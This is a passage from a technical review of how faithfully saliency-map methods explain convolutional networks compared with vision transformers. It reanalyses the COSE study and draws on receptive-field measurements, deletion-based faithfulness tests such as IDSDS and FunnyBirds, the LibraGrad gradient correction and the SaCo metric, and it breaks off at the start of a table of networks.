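DINO, MoCo v3, iBOT and SparK are self-supervised training methods. The main text says that each model reached an average accuracy of at least 75 per cent across the datasets, but the self-supervised ConvNeXt averaged only 68.5 per cent and misclassified more than half of the flowers in Oxford102. In the supplement, the threshold applies instead to the average of all the models on each dataset, and the lowest of these averages is 75.1 per cent, for CUB200.

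The six transformers averaged 89.9 per cent and the five convolutional networks 83.7. Most of this difference comes from the self-supervised ConvNeXt. Without it, the convolutional networks average 87.5 per cent.

### Average scores for each backbone

Daroya and colleagues print one COSE score for each combination of backbone, dataset and method. Averaging these scores over the five datasets gives, in per cent:

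| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| **All methods** | **54.1** | **60.0** | **60.6** | **62.8** |

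The two transformers average 61.7 per cent and the two convolutional networks 57.0, a gap of 4.7 points. But ConvNeXt is 5.9 points above ResNet-50, so the two convolutional networks differ more than the family averages do. ConvNeXt is less than a point below Swin-T. Without ResNet-50, the transformers' lead shrinks to 1.8 points.

These are plain averages of the printed scores, which pool unequal numbers of models. The paper's overall scores match an average that counts ResNet-50 three times, ConvNeXt and Swin-T twice each, and ViT-B/16 four times, consistent with the supplement's list of models. For Grad-CAM, this weighting gives the printed 64.66 per cent, while a plain average gives 64.41. Counting each model once widens the gap between the families to 5.7 points, because ResNet-50, the lowest-scoring backbone, then makes up three of the five convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16, the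 highest-scoring, makes up four of the six transformers.

The claim that transformers lead for every dataset and method depends on this weighting. In the plain averages, convolutional networks lead in one of the 35 combinations, Guided IG on Oxford102, by 56.83 per cent to 56.27. When every model counts once, transformers lead that combination by 57.40 to 56.45.

The family averages also don't show how often ConvNeXt beats a transformer. With Grad-CAM++ it beats both transformers on all five datasets, and with Guided IG its average is 3.1 points higher than Swin-T's. Two transformers, five datasets and seven methods give 70 comparisons for each convolutional network. ConvNeXt scores higher than the transformer in 18 of its 70, and ResNet-50 in one.

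ConvNeXt still loses the other 52. Its average also depends heavily on Grad-CAM++. Without that method, ConvNeXt's average would be 2.2 points behind Swin-T's and 4.1 behind ViT-B/16's. The printed scores therefore favour the transformers over ConvNeXt, but by less than the family averages suggest, and not for every method.

### Sensitivity and consistency separately

According to Daroya and colleagues, transformers had higher sensitivity for almost every dataset and method. Consistency results were mixed. Convolutional networks did better with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and on CUB200, though Daroya and colleagues call the difference negligible overall. The transformers' lead in COSE therefore comes mainly from sensitivity.

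The paper doesn't report consistency and sensitivity separately for each backbone, but an example shows how large the difference in sensitivity could be. On CUB200, Grad-CAM has a COSE of 44.01 per cent with ResNet-50 and 64.80 per cent with ViT-B/16. If its consistency were 0.9 on both networks, its sensitivity would be 0.29 on ResNet-50 and 0.51 on ViT-B/16.

Random noise scores very well on sensitivity, so higher sensitivity is not always a good sign. But if the maps for transformers were just noisier, their consistency should have been clearly lower. It wasn't, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. The choice of image pairs is harder to rule out as an explanation.

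### Each network has its own set of pairs

COSE scores each network on different pairs because each network keeps its label on different pictures. This could produce a gap between two networks' scores even if their maps changed in the same way.

Suppose we change the contrast of a photograph in six steps, from weak to strong. For both networks, the SSIM between the new map and the original falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first network changes its label from the fourth step onwards, and the second only at the sixth:

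| Network | Steps with the same label | Consistency | Steps with a new label | Sensitivity | COSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust | 1 to 3 | 0.8 | 4 to 6 | 0.5 | 61.5% |
| More robust | 1 to 5 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.6 | 64.6% |

The maps are equally good by construction, but the more robust network scores 3.1 points higher. Its sensitivity is higher because its label changes only under the strongest alteration, and its consistency is lower because that average includes more of the difficult pairs. Daroya and colleagues report a similar pattern for transformers, at least for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on the bird photographs.

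It is uncertain whether this happened in the experiment. It would require the maps to change more under stronger transformations, and Daroya and colleagues contradict themselves on that point. It would also require the transformers to have kept their labels more often, but the paper doesn't report how often each network's label changed. The transformers were more accurate on average, which would fit, but a network can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its label easily when someone alters them.

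The mix of checkpoints and transformed images in the sensitivity average can have a similar effect. A network that learns a dataset quickly has few checkpoints that disagree with its final version. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 0.7 on transformed images and 0.4 on checkpoints, and a consistency of 0.6. Its COSE is 57.4 per cent if half of the pairs with a new label come from checkpoints, and 61.9 per cent if only a fifth do. The 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the families.

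A fairer comparison would use only pairs for which all the networks keep their label or all of them change it. It would also score checkpoints separately from transformed images. Daroya and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run this comparison.

### Weak models and a small sample

The self-supervised ConvNeXt adds to the problem. It is 48 per cent accurate on Oxford102, so it probably changes its label more easily than the other networks, and many of its labels are wrong both before and after the change. In the published scores, it has the same weight as the supervised ConvNeXt, which is 80 per cent accurate on the same dataset.

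We can't tell from the printed scores whether the weak model raised or lowered ConvNeXt's average. ConvNeXt scores 59.7 per cent on Oxford102, close to its overall average of 60.0, so any effect may have been small. Low accuracy does not explain ResNet-50's last place, because its three versions averaged about 87 per cent accuracy, well above the average for ConvNeXt's two versions.

Two backbones per family are also too few to support a general claim about transformers. If the four backbones differed only for reasons unrelated to attention or convolution, and every ranking were equally likely, the two transformers would still take the top two places one time in six. The many datasets, methods and versions don't remove this problem, because they all use the same four designs.

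Scores also vary widely within a family of networks. For Grad-CAM++, the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt have scores 20.5 points apart. Nishankar and colleagues, who tested a wider range of transformers, found large differences among them too.

### Whether a global view explains the gap

Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers score higher because attention lets them use information from the whole image. Each convolutional filter covers only a small area, which they say may limit the information available to saliency methods. They did not test this explanation.

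The receptive field of a value inside a network is the part of the image that can affect that value. According to *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), the receptive field is 427 pixels wide for Wide-ResNet-50-2, a variant of ResNet-50 with more feature maps in its layers. That is wider than a photograph 224 pixels wide.

But the pixels in the receptive field don't all influence the output equally, because a pixel near the centre can reach it through many more paths in the network than a pixel near the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which Daroya and colleagues cite, shows that this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The pixels with a noticeable influence, called the effective receptive field, fill only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

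This supports part of the argument about ResNet-50. The argument is weaker for the other backbones, because Swin-T restricts attention to local windows. *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) notes that these windows reduce a transformer's global receptive field to a fixed region, though one still larger than that of an ordinary convolutional layer. ConvNeXt's filters are larger than usual, at 7 by 7, and *FFNet* (Yun, Lee and Ro, 2024) describes them as equal in size to Swin's windows.

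Two studies measured effective receptive fields in the same way. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced the measure and applied it to ResNets. Yun and colleagues later used it for ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT-B, a transformer with the same basic design as ViT-B/16. In both studies, the researchers enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the central position of the last feature map. They then looked for the smallest central area that contained a given share of the contributions:

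| Network | Kind | Area with 50% of the contributions | Area with 99% of the contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 3.2% of the image | 22.4% of the image |
| Swin-B | transformer | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 24.5% | 98.3% |

On this measure, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B has a larger field than the transformer Swin-B. The area that supplies half of Swin-B's contributions is hardly larger than the corresponding area for ResNet-101. Whether a network is a transformer or a convolutional network is therefore a poor guide to how much of the image it uses.

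If field size determined COSE, ViT-B/16 would score highest, followed by ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ResNet-50. The actual order is the same except that Swin-T scores slightly higher than ConvNeXt. This is a fairly good match, but four networks are little evidence, and for three of them field size was measured on larger related networks. The match is also weaker for individual methods. For example, ResNet-50 scores higher than ConvNeXt with BlurIG, and ConvNeXt scores higher than ViT-B/16 with Grad-CAM++.

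The percentages also understate how much of an image a ResNet can use at ordinary image sizes. In these enlarged photographs, 3.2 per cent of the area is a square about 183 pixels wide, which would fill two thirds of a 224-pixel photograph, so even the central position in a ResNet can use much of the picture.

*TransNeXt* (2023) compares the small versions of ConvNeXt and Swin, including Swin-T. Both have blocky effective receptive fields, which the paper attributes to Swin's windows and ConvNeXt's filters. The resemblance is partly deliberate. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) created ConvNeXt by changing an ordinary convolutional network step by step to resemble a transformer like Swin-T, using only standard convolutional parts. The paper also points out that the two kinds of network build in similar assumptions about images.

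### Which methods should benefit from a global view

In all four networks of the COSE study, the class score can depend on the whole image. ResNet-50, for example, averages over every position in its last grid, so each part of the image can affect the score even if each position has a limited receptive field. Five of the methods measure how this score responds to the image. Only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ take their maps from a grid inside the network, where the receptive field of a single position directly affects the map.

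If limited receptive fields caused the gap, we would expect it to be largest for those two methods. It isn't:

| Method | Transformers' lead in average COSE |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.7 points |
| Grad-CAM | 6.5 points |
| BlurIG | 5.8 points |
| SmoothGrad | 5.0 points |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.8 points |
| LIME | 2.7 points |
| Guided IG | 2.4 points |

The other methods use gradients that pass through the local filters, so the filters could affect their maps indirectly. But Daroya and colleagues would need to explain more specifically how the filters make these maps less consistent or less sensitive.

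A wider view may even make a Grad-CAM map worse, because Grad-CAM assumes that each value in the grid describes the corresponding place in the photograph. That link weakens if every position takes in information from everywhere. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the attention heads in a ViT work globally but that each token remains tied to its own patch. The paper attributes this to the skip connections, which carry a token's earlier values past the attention step. These connections may therefore contribute as much as attention does to the accuracy of a ViT's Grad-CAM map.

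Nishankar and colleagues describe a case where the link doesn't seem to hold. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which takes less computation and also gives every position a global receptive field. In a check on 20 images, its final features varied about half as much from place to place as Swin's (coefficient of variation 0.29 compared with 0.56), and its Grad-CAM maps often missed the object. They attribute this to the global receptive field spreading the features too evenly. They also argue that global attention makes Grad-CAM++ unstable on ViT-B/16, because the Grad-CAM++ formula divides by a sum that can come close to zero when every token affects the class score.

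A convolutional network with a global receptive field would be a more direct test. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* presents RepLKNet-31, which has filters of up to 31 by 31 pixels. The area with 99 per cent of its contributions covers 98.6 per cent of the image, about the same as for DeiT-B. RepLKNet-31 should score about as high as ViT-B/16 if the receptive field explains the transformers' higher scores, and closer to the other convolutional networks if attention itself does.

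The same paper makes a comparison of this kind for shape bias, the share of a network's predictions based on an object's shape instead of its texture. RepLKNet had a higher shape bias than Swin, and the paper concludes that the effective receptive field matters more for shape bias than attention does. No one seems to have made such a comparison with COSE.

### Pre-training and model size

Daroya and colleagues also speculated that the gap might come from transformers' better spatial understanding. Earlier work had found that self-supervised transformers do better than similarly trained convolutional networks at segmentation, marking which pixels belong to an object. If this ability also improved saliency maps, self-supervised transformers should score higher than supervised ones.

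In the supplement, Daroya and colleagues report little difference in average COSE between the two kinds of pre-training, either for transformers or for all the networks together. Self-supervised networks did score higher with BlurIG and Guided IG, but they scored lower with Grad-CAM++. Because these differences go in both directions, they do not support the idea that self-supervised training generally makes a network easier to explain. Transformers may still have a better spatial understanding for other reasons, but this comparison gives no evidence that such understanding raises COSE.

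Model size made little difference either. ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 had similar average scores, as did ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, so size alone is less likely to explain the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The ResNet result is also relevant to the receptive-field explanation, because ResNet-101's theoretical receptive field is 971 pixels wide, more than twice the 427 pixels of Wide-ResNet-50-2. But the extra layers may not have enlarged the effective field much. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* found almost no difference in effective size between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, although the theoretical field of ResNet-152 is about 50 per cent wider.

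## Faithfulness tests that compare architectures

COSE compares saliency maps with one another, so a high score doesn't show that a map marks what the network used. Faithfulness tests check this more directly by removing parts of an image and measuring how the network's output changes. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) presents such a test, designed to compare different networks. In it, the maps for ViT-B/16 were less correct than those for two convolutional networks, which conflicts with Daroya and colleagues' finding.

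### Why the usual deletion test cannot compare networks

The most common faithfulness test is incremental deletion. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used it on ViT-B/16. They set the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring patch in the saliency map, and tracked the network's performance, then repeated the test in the opposite order. With a good map, performance should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so they scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, their own method scored 0.38 and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, scored 0.27.

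Comparing two faithfulness scores from the same network is reasonably fair. Comparing a score for ViT-B/16 with one for ResNet-50 is much riskier, because blank patches affect some networks more than others. As Sundararajan and colleagues observed, the class score may fall only because the network was never trained on incomplete images.

Hesse and colleagues measured how accurate several networks remained on ImageNet when they deleted the most damaging of 16 patches from each picture. They did this before and after training the networks on pictures with missing patches. Their figures give these losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

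| Network | Loss before this training | Loss after this training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.2 | 23.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.5 | 18.2 |

About a third of ResNet-50's loss disappeared once the network had become used to missing patches, so that part probably came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. For ViT-B/16, less than a quarter disappeared. An ordinary deletion test would include this difference between the networks in the saliency maps' scores.

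The test scores also depend on how confident a network is. Suppose a two-class network scores "gull" 2 points higher than "tern" on the whole picture, 1 point higher after one deletion, and equal after another. The probabilities of "gull" are then 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, with an average of 0.70. A second network whose class scores are all twice as large makes the same decision on every picture, but its probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, with an average of 0.79. Because a lower average is better in this test, the second network's map gets a worse test score even if the two maps are identical.

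*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) contains a real example of this problem. It uses insertion, the reverse of deletion, which starts from a blank picture and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. The researchers removed 70 or 90 per cent of a transformer's weights and retrained it to copy another network's outputs, a method called distillation. The maps' advantage over random maps grew by 0.05 and 0.03 respectively. But the insertion score fell when measured as a fraction of the network's confidence in the whole picture.

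Earlier attempts to fix the deletion test created new problems. Some researchers used only the 250 pictures that a network classified correctly with the most confidence, but Hesse and colleagues object that these may not be typical. A method called ROAR retrains the network after each round of deletions, so each saliency method is tested on a different network. Deletion can also reveal the class it is meant to hide. If a map marks a gull precisely, deleting the marked pixels leaves a gull-shaped hole that a network can recognize.

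### The choice of fill

A tester also has to choose what to replace the deleted pixels with. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried 11 kinds of fill on a ResNet-50, including zeros, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. They scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the methods' ranking changed considerably depending on the fill. The rankings for a ViT were unstable too.

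They show that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise ξ to the pixel changes the output by wᵢξ, whatever the pixel's value. Suppose two pixels have weights of 1 and 3 and values of 1 and 0.2. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, while adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes it by an average of 0.5 and 1.5. The two tests therefore rank the pixels in opposite order.

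Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, the best methods when removed pixels are filled with zeros are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and two methods that hide parts of the picture. When the pixels are filled with uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. A tester's choice of fill can therefore favour a method unintentionally.

A good fill should remove information without making the picture too unfamiliar to the network. None of the standard fills did both. Those that removed more information also made the pictures less like the network's training images. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80 per cent of its score came from such unfamiliar pictures.

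Filling a deleted region with realistic content doesn't solve the problem, because it can put back the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it will add more snow.

One solution is to compute a separate fill for each network, an image that brings the values in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. These images look very different between networks. Using the same fill for every network is therefore a problem when comparing architectures, because a plain grey patch may carry no information for ResNet-50 but some for ViT-B/16.

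### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues avoid most of these problems by making missing patches a normal part of training and deleting only one patch at a time. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet for 30 passes through the data. In half of the training pictures, replace one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros.
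2. For each test picture, record how far the score of the correct class falls when each of the 16 patches is deleted in turn.
3. Add up the saliency map's scores within each patch.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all the test pictures.

In symbols,

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big\langle A(f_{t_n}, x_n)_{p_m} \big\rangle,\; \big\langle f_{t_n}(x_n) - f_{t_n}(x_n^{p_m}) \big\rangle \Big)$$

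where N is the number of pictures, $t_n$ is the correct class of picture $x_n$, and $x_n^{p_m}$ is the picture without patch m. The first list contains the map's sum for each patch, the second contains the drops, and r is the Spearman correlation. A score of 1 means that the map ranks the patches exactly as the drops do, and a random map scores about 0.

Here is an invented example with four patches. The network's score for "gull" is 10 on the whole picture:

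| Deleted patch | Score for "gull" | Drop | Rank of drop | Map's sum | Rank of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 6 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Wing | 7 | 3 | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Water | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Sky | 10.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Every rank is off by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. For n patches without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

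where d is the difference between the two ranks of a patch. If all of the network's scores were twice as large, the drops would double but their ranks would stay the same, and the result would still be 0.6. This is why a difference in confidence alone can't change the IDSDS.

The test also chooses its patches independently of the map and the picture, so the shape of the removed area can't reveal the class. Because each patch covers several grid cells, a finer Grad-CAM grid is less of an advantage than in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, each patch is 56 pixels wide and covers about 3 cells of ResNet-50's grid or 12 cells of ViT-B/16's.

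Hesse and colleagues checked whether their ranking of the methods depended on the fill or the number of patches. The rankings had correlations with the original of 0.99 when the fill was random noise and 0.96 when it was a blurred picture. The correlation was 0.93 with 4 patches and 0.90 with 64. The test is thus much less sensitive to the fill than incremental deletion was in Picard and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different sets of fills.

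Fine-tuning changes the network, so the test doesn't measure the original one, though the change seems small. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original ResNet-50 and its fine-tuned version, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

### Results for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

For most methods, the maps were more correct on VGG-16, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, than on ResNet-50, and least correct on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues present this comparison as a plot, and their appendix gives exact scores only for ResNet-50 and two networks designed to be explainable. The following scores are for ResNet-50, with higher values better in all three tests:

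| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion without fine-tuning | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of uniform noise | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |

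Grad-CAM clearly leads in both tests that use unfamiliar pictures, but falls slightly behind Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline once the network has trained on images with missing patches. Even the best of these methods has a correlation of only about 0.25 with the drops, so the maps for ViT-B/16 did worse than an already low standard.

Methods made for transformers didn't close the gap. Attention rollout ranked in the middle on ViT-B/16. Chefer LRP, which combines attention with a relevance score passed back through the network, tied for first with Integrated Gradients using a noise baseline.

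Network design also affected scores within the same family. Scores fell steadily from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, and most methods did worse on a wider ResNet-50. On COSE, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 had scored about the same. Removing batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer using averages from training, improved the scores of all the methods Hesse and colleagues examined. Removing the remaining bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, improved almost all of them further. The researchers found the same effects of depth, normalization and bias in VGG networks.

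More accurate networks tended to have less correct maps. After fine-tuning, VGG-16 was 72.1 per cent accurate on ImageNet, ResNet-50 76.9 per cent and ViT-B/16 82.7 per cent, but their IDSDS scores rank them in the reverse order. The low score of ViT-B/16 could therefore be due more to whatever makes accurate networks hard to explain than to attention. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it includes only one transformer and leaves out both Swin-T and ConvNeXt.

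ViT-B/16 also loses the least accuracy when a patch is missing. If each deletion barely changes the output, small accidental differences may determine how the drops rank, so even a good map would correlate weakly with them. *HiLRP* (2026) makes this argument about a related measure, faithfulness correlation, on modern vision transformers. All the methods it compared scored between −0.072 and 0.085, too close together to tell good maps from bad. Nishankar and colleagues also found that this measure separated the methods poorly.

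A network that is robust to missing patches can still have a high IDSDS, though. BagNet-33, one of the two explainable networks, scored 0.797 even though it lost only 13 points of accuracy when its most damaging patch was missing, less than ViT-B/16 did. It processes small patches separately and combines the results with a linear classifier, so the effect of deleting one patch depends little on the others. In a transformer, patches interact. If either of two dogs is enough for the label "dog", deleting one changes little, so that dog counts as unimportant in the test even though the network may have used both.

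### Removing parts from synthetic birds

In an earlier study, *FunnyBirds*, the same researchers (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They could remove a whole body part, such as the beak, without leaving a hole by rendering the bird again without it. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts could belong to.

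The test of correctness works like IDSDS, but with five body parts instead of 16 patches. The researchers rescaled the correlation to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Here ρₙ is the rank correlation between the map's scores for the parts of bird n and the drops from removing them. The test rescales the average correlation to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship. Hesse and colleagues (2024) report scores of 0.587 for Integrated Gradients and 0.555 for Grad-CAM, which correspond to average correlations of 0.17 and 0.11. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts, even where they found the important area.

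FunnyBirds also has a better test of sensitivity to the class than COSE does, because it checks whether the map changes in the right places, while a high sensitivity in COSE requires only that the map change. The researchers pick two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture. If one has the same beak and feet and the other has the same eyes and tail, the map for the first species should give more weight to the beak and feet, and the map for the second should give more weight to the eyes and tail. The test uses only pictures in which removing the parts has the expected effect on the network.

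The overall score averages correctness, sensitivity to the class, and completeness, which measures whether the map includes all the parts the network needs. Methods that work with any network consistently scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, as they later did in the IDSDS study. For these bird images, the older methods Grad-CAM and gradient times input also seemed to work better on both convolutional networks than on ViT-B/16. However, ViT-B/16 explained with Chefer LRP, a method designed for transformers, had the second-highest overall score in the study, behind BagNet.

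### FullGrad-completeness and LibraGrad

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, propose a reason why gradient methods should have trouble with transformers. It involves a property called FullGrad-completeness. A network f has this property if its output equals the sum of two kinds of contributions:

$$f(x) = \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i b_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

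The first sum multiplies each input value xⱼ by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The second does the same for every bias bᵢ in the network. If the equation holds, the two sums add up to the whole output.

For example, take f(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) at x = 2. The output is 5 and the gradient with respect to x is 3, so the input contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The bias is −1 and its gradient is 1, so it contributes −1. The two contributions sum to 5, as required.

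The equation holds for any function that is linear plus a constant near the input. Convolutions, average pooling and ReLU all qualify, except where a ReLU's input is exactly zero. Batch normalization also qualifies, because a trained network uses fixed averages from training. Mehri and colleagues prove that chaining such layers or adding their outputs preserves the property, so a classical network such as ResNet-50 has it. Batch normalization therefore can't have lowered the scores in Hesse and colleagues' experiment by breaking completeness.

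Transformers contain steps that multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another. For f(x) = x · x at x = 3, the output is 9 but the gradient is 6, so the input's contribution is 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output. The total contribution is also twice the output for any product whose factors are both FullGrad-complete. Attention has a similar problem because it multiplies each token's information by a weight, and both depend on the image. The error there isn't exactly a factor of two because the softmax function that produces the weights is not complete.

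Layer normalization causes the opposite error. It subtracts the mean μ of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant. The values (1, 3) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (−1, 1). Doubling them to (2, 6) doubles the mean and the standard deviation too, and the result is again (−1, 1). Making all the values slightly larger in proportion has no effect on the output, so the gradients times the values add up to almost zero. The values receive no credit overall, although the output comes entirely from them.

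LibraGrad corrects both errors when computing gradients and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. It treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants, which makes the remaining calculation linear. For some products, it halves the gradients instead, which reduces the contribution in the x · x example from 18 to 9.

Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on seven transformers, most of them large, with a deletion test. A higher score means that accuracy falls faster when the highest-scoring parts disappear, and random maps score 25.4. The averages were:

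| Method | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad+, which sums contributions over all layers | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| XGradCAM+, a relative of Grad-CAM | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| GradCAM+, a variant of Grad-CAM | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| TokenTM, made for transformers | 49.8 | 51.7 |

These are large gains for most of the methods, and FullGrad+ overtook TokenTM. The tables include exceptions to the improvement, which Mehri and colleagues call universal. On BEiT2, TokenTM's score fell from 39.6 to 38.3. On a very large DeiT3, GradCAM+ improved in the deletion test, but its score for marking the object fell from 60.3 to 46.7.

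Correcting for layer normalization had the greatest effect. On one transformer, EVA2, FullGrad+ had a deletion score of 71.7 with the full correction, 65.2 without the correction for attention, and 49.9 without the correction for layer normalization. The correction also helped on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that adopted layer normalization from transformers, should lack FullGrad-completeness for the same reason. The argument is therefore more about the difference between classical convolutional networks and newer designs than about the difference between convolution and attention.

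Integrated Gradients has its own completeness property, but it held poorly on these transformers. With 50 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the output by an average of 6.2, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input. Daroya and colleagues used only 25 steps.

LibraGrad shows that ordinary gradients make poor maps for many transformers. Mehri and colleagues tested no convolutional networks, so their results can't show whether the corrected maps for a transformer are as faithful as ordinary maps for ResNet-50.

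### SaCo and the faithfulness of transformer maps

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) also studies only transformers. Its test, SaCo, sorts the pixels by saliency score and divides them into ten equal groups. It then replaces one group at a time with the picture's average colour and measures how far the network's confidence falls.

SaCo compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher saliency also causes the larger drop, SaCo adds the difference between their saliencies to a total, and otherwise subtracts it. It then divides the total by the sum of all the differences. For example, suppose three groups have saliencies of 50, 30 and 20 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Two pairs are in the right order and add 20 and 30, while the last two groups are in the wrong order and subtract 10. The score is 40/60, or 0.67. Scores run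 from −1 to 1, and random maps score about 0.

The averages over three transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) on ImageNet were:

| Method | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.01 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 |
| Partial LRP | 0.31 |
| ATTCAT | 0.36 |
| Transformer Attribution (Chefer LRP) | 0.39 |
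| Transformer-MM | 0.46 |

Two methods were barely better than random maps, and Grad-CAM, which had the highest COSE on ViT-B/16, scored only 0.11. The best methods combine attention with gradients. The last layer's attention alone scored 0.18, adding gradients raised this to 0.38, and also combining all the layers raised it to 0.46.

Wu and colleagues also found that ordinary deletion tests sometimes ranked random maps above established methods. Integrated Gradients did best in three tests that removed the most important pixels first, and worst in a test that removed the least important first. SaCo avoids this dependence on order, but its masked pictures still differ from the images the networks were trained on, and the map determines the shape of the mask. Without scores for convolutional networks to compare with, the low values in the table show only that a high COSE on a transformer doesn't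 guarantee a faithful map.

### How COSE and the deletion scores can both be right

Suppose a method's map in the four-patch example ranked the sky first, then the water, the wing and the head. Its correlation with the drops would be −1, the worst possible. But the method would still score well on COSE if it produced the same map after a change of brightness and a very different one after a change of label. Conversely, maps that correctly mark the beak for two species of tern would do well in a deletion test but lower the method's sensitivity score in COSE.

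The tests also use different features of the maps. IDSDS sums the scores within large patches, so fine details in an Integrated Gradients map can move within a patch without changing the result. The same movement lowers the SSIM and therefore the consistency. IDSDS also keeps negative scores, while COSE requires maps with values between 0 and 1. When Hesse and colleagues took absolute values, the IDSDS score of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 fell from 0.196 to 0.111.

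The two studies trained even the networks with the same names differently. Daroya and colleagues used birds, flowers and other small datasets, with flips and colour changes, while Hesse and colleagues used ImageNet, with missing patches. Maps for ViT-B/16 may therefore respond more strongly to a change of label than maps for ResNet-50, yet rank the parts of a picture less accurately. The deletion results are more relevant to someone who wants to know which part of a photograph led to a diagnosis, because COSE never checks whether the marked part affected the output.

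## Comparisons by localization, stability and human judgement

Hesse and colleagues' deletion tests included only one transformer, ViT-B/16. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a wider comparison of 13 saliency methods on eight networks:

| Network | Design |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches |
| Swin-B | a larger version of Swin-T, with attention inside windows |
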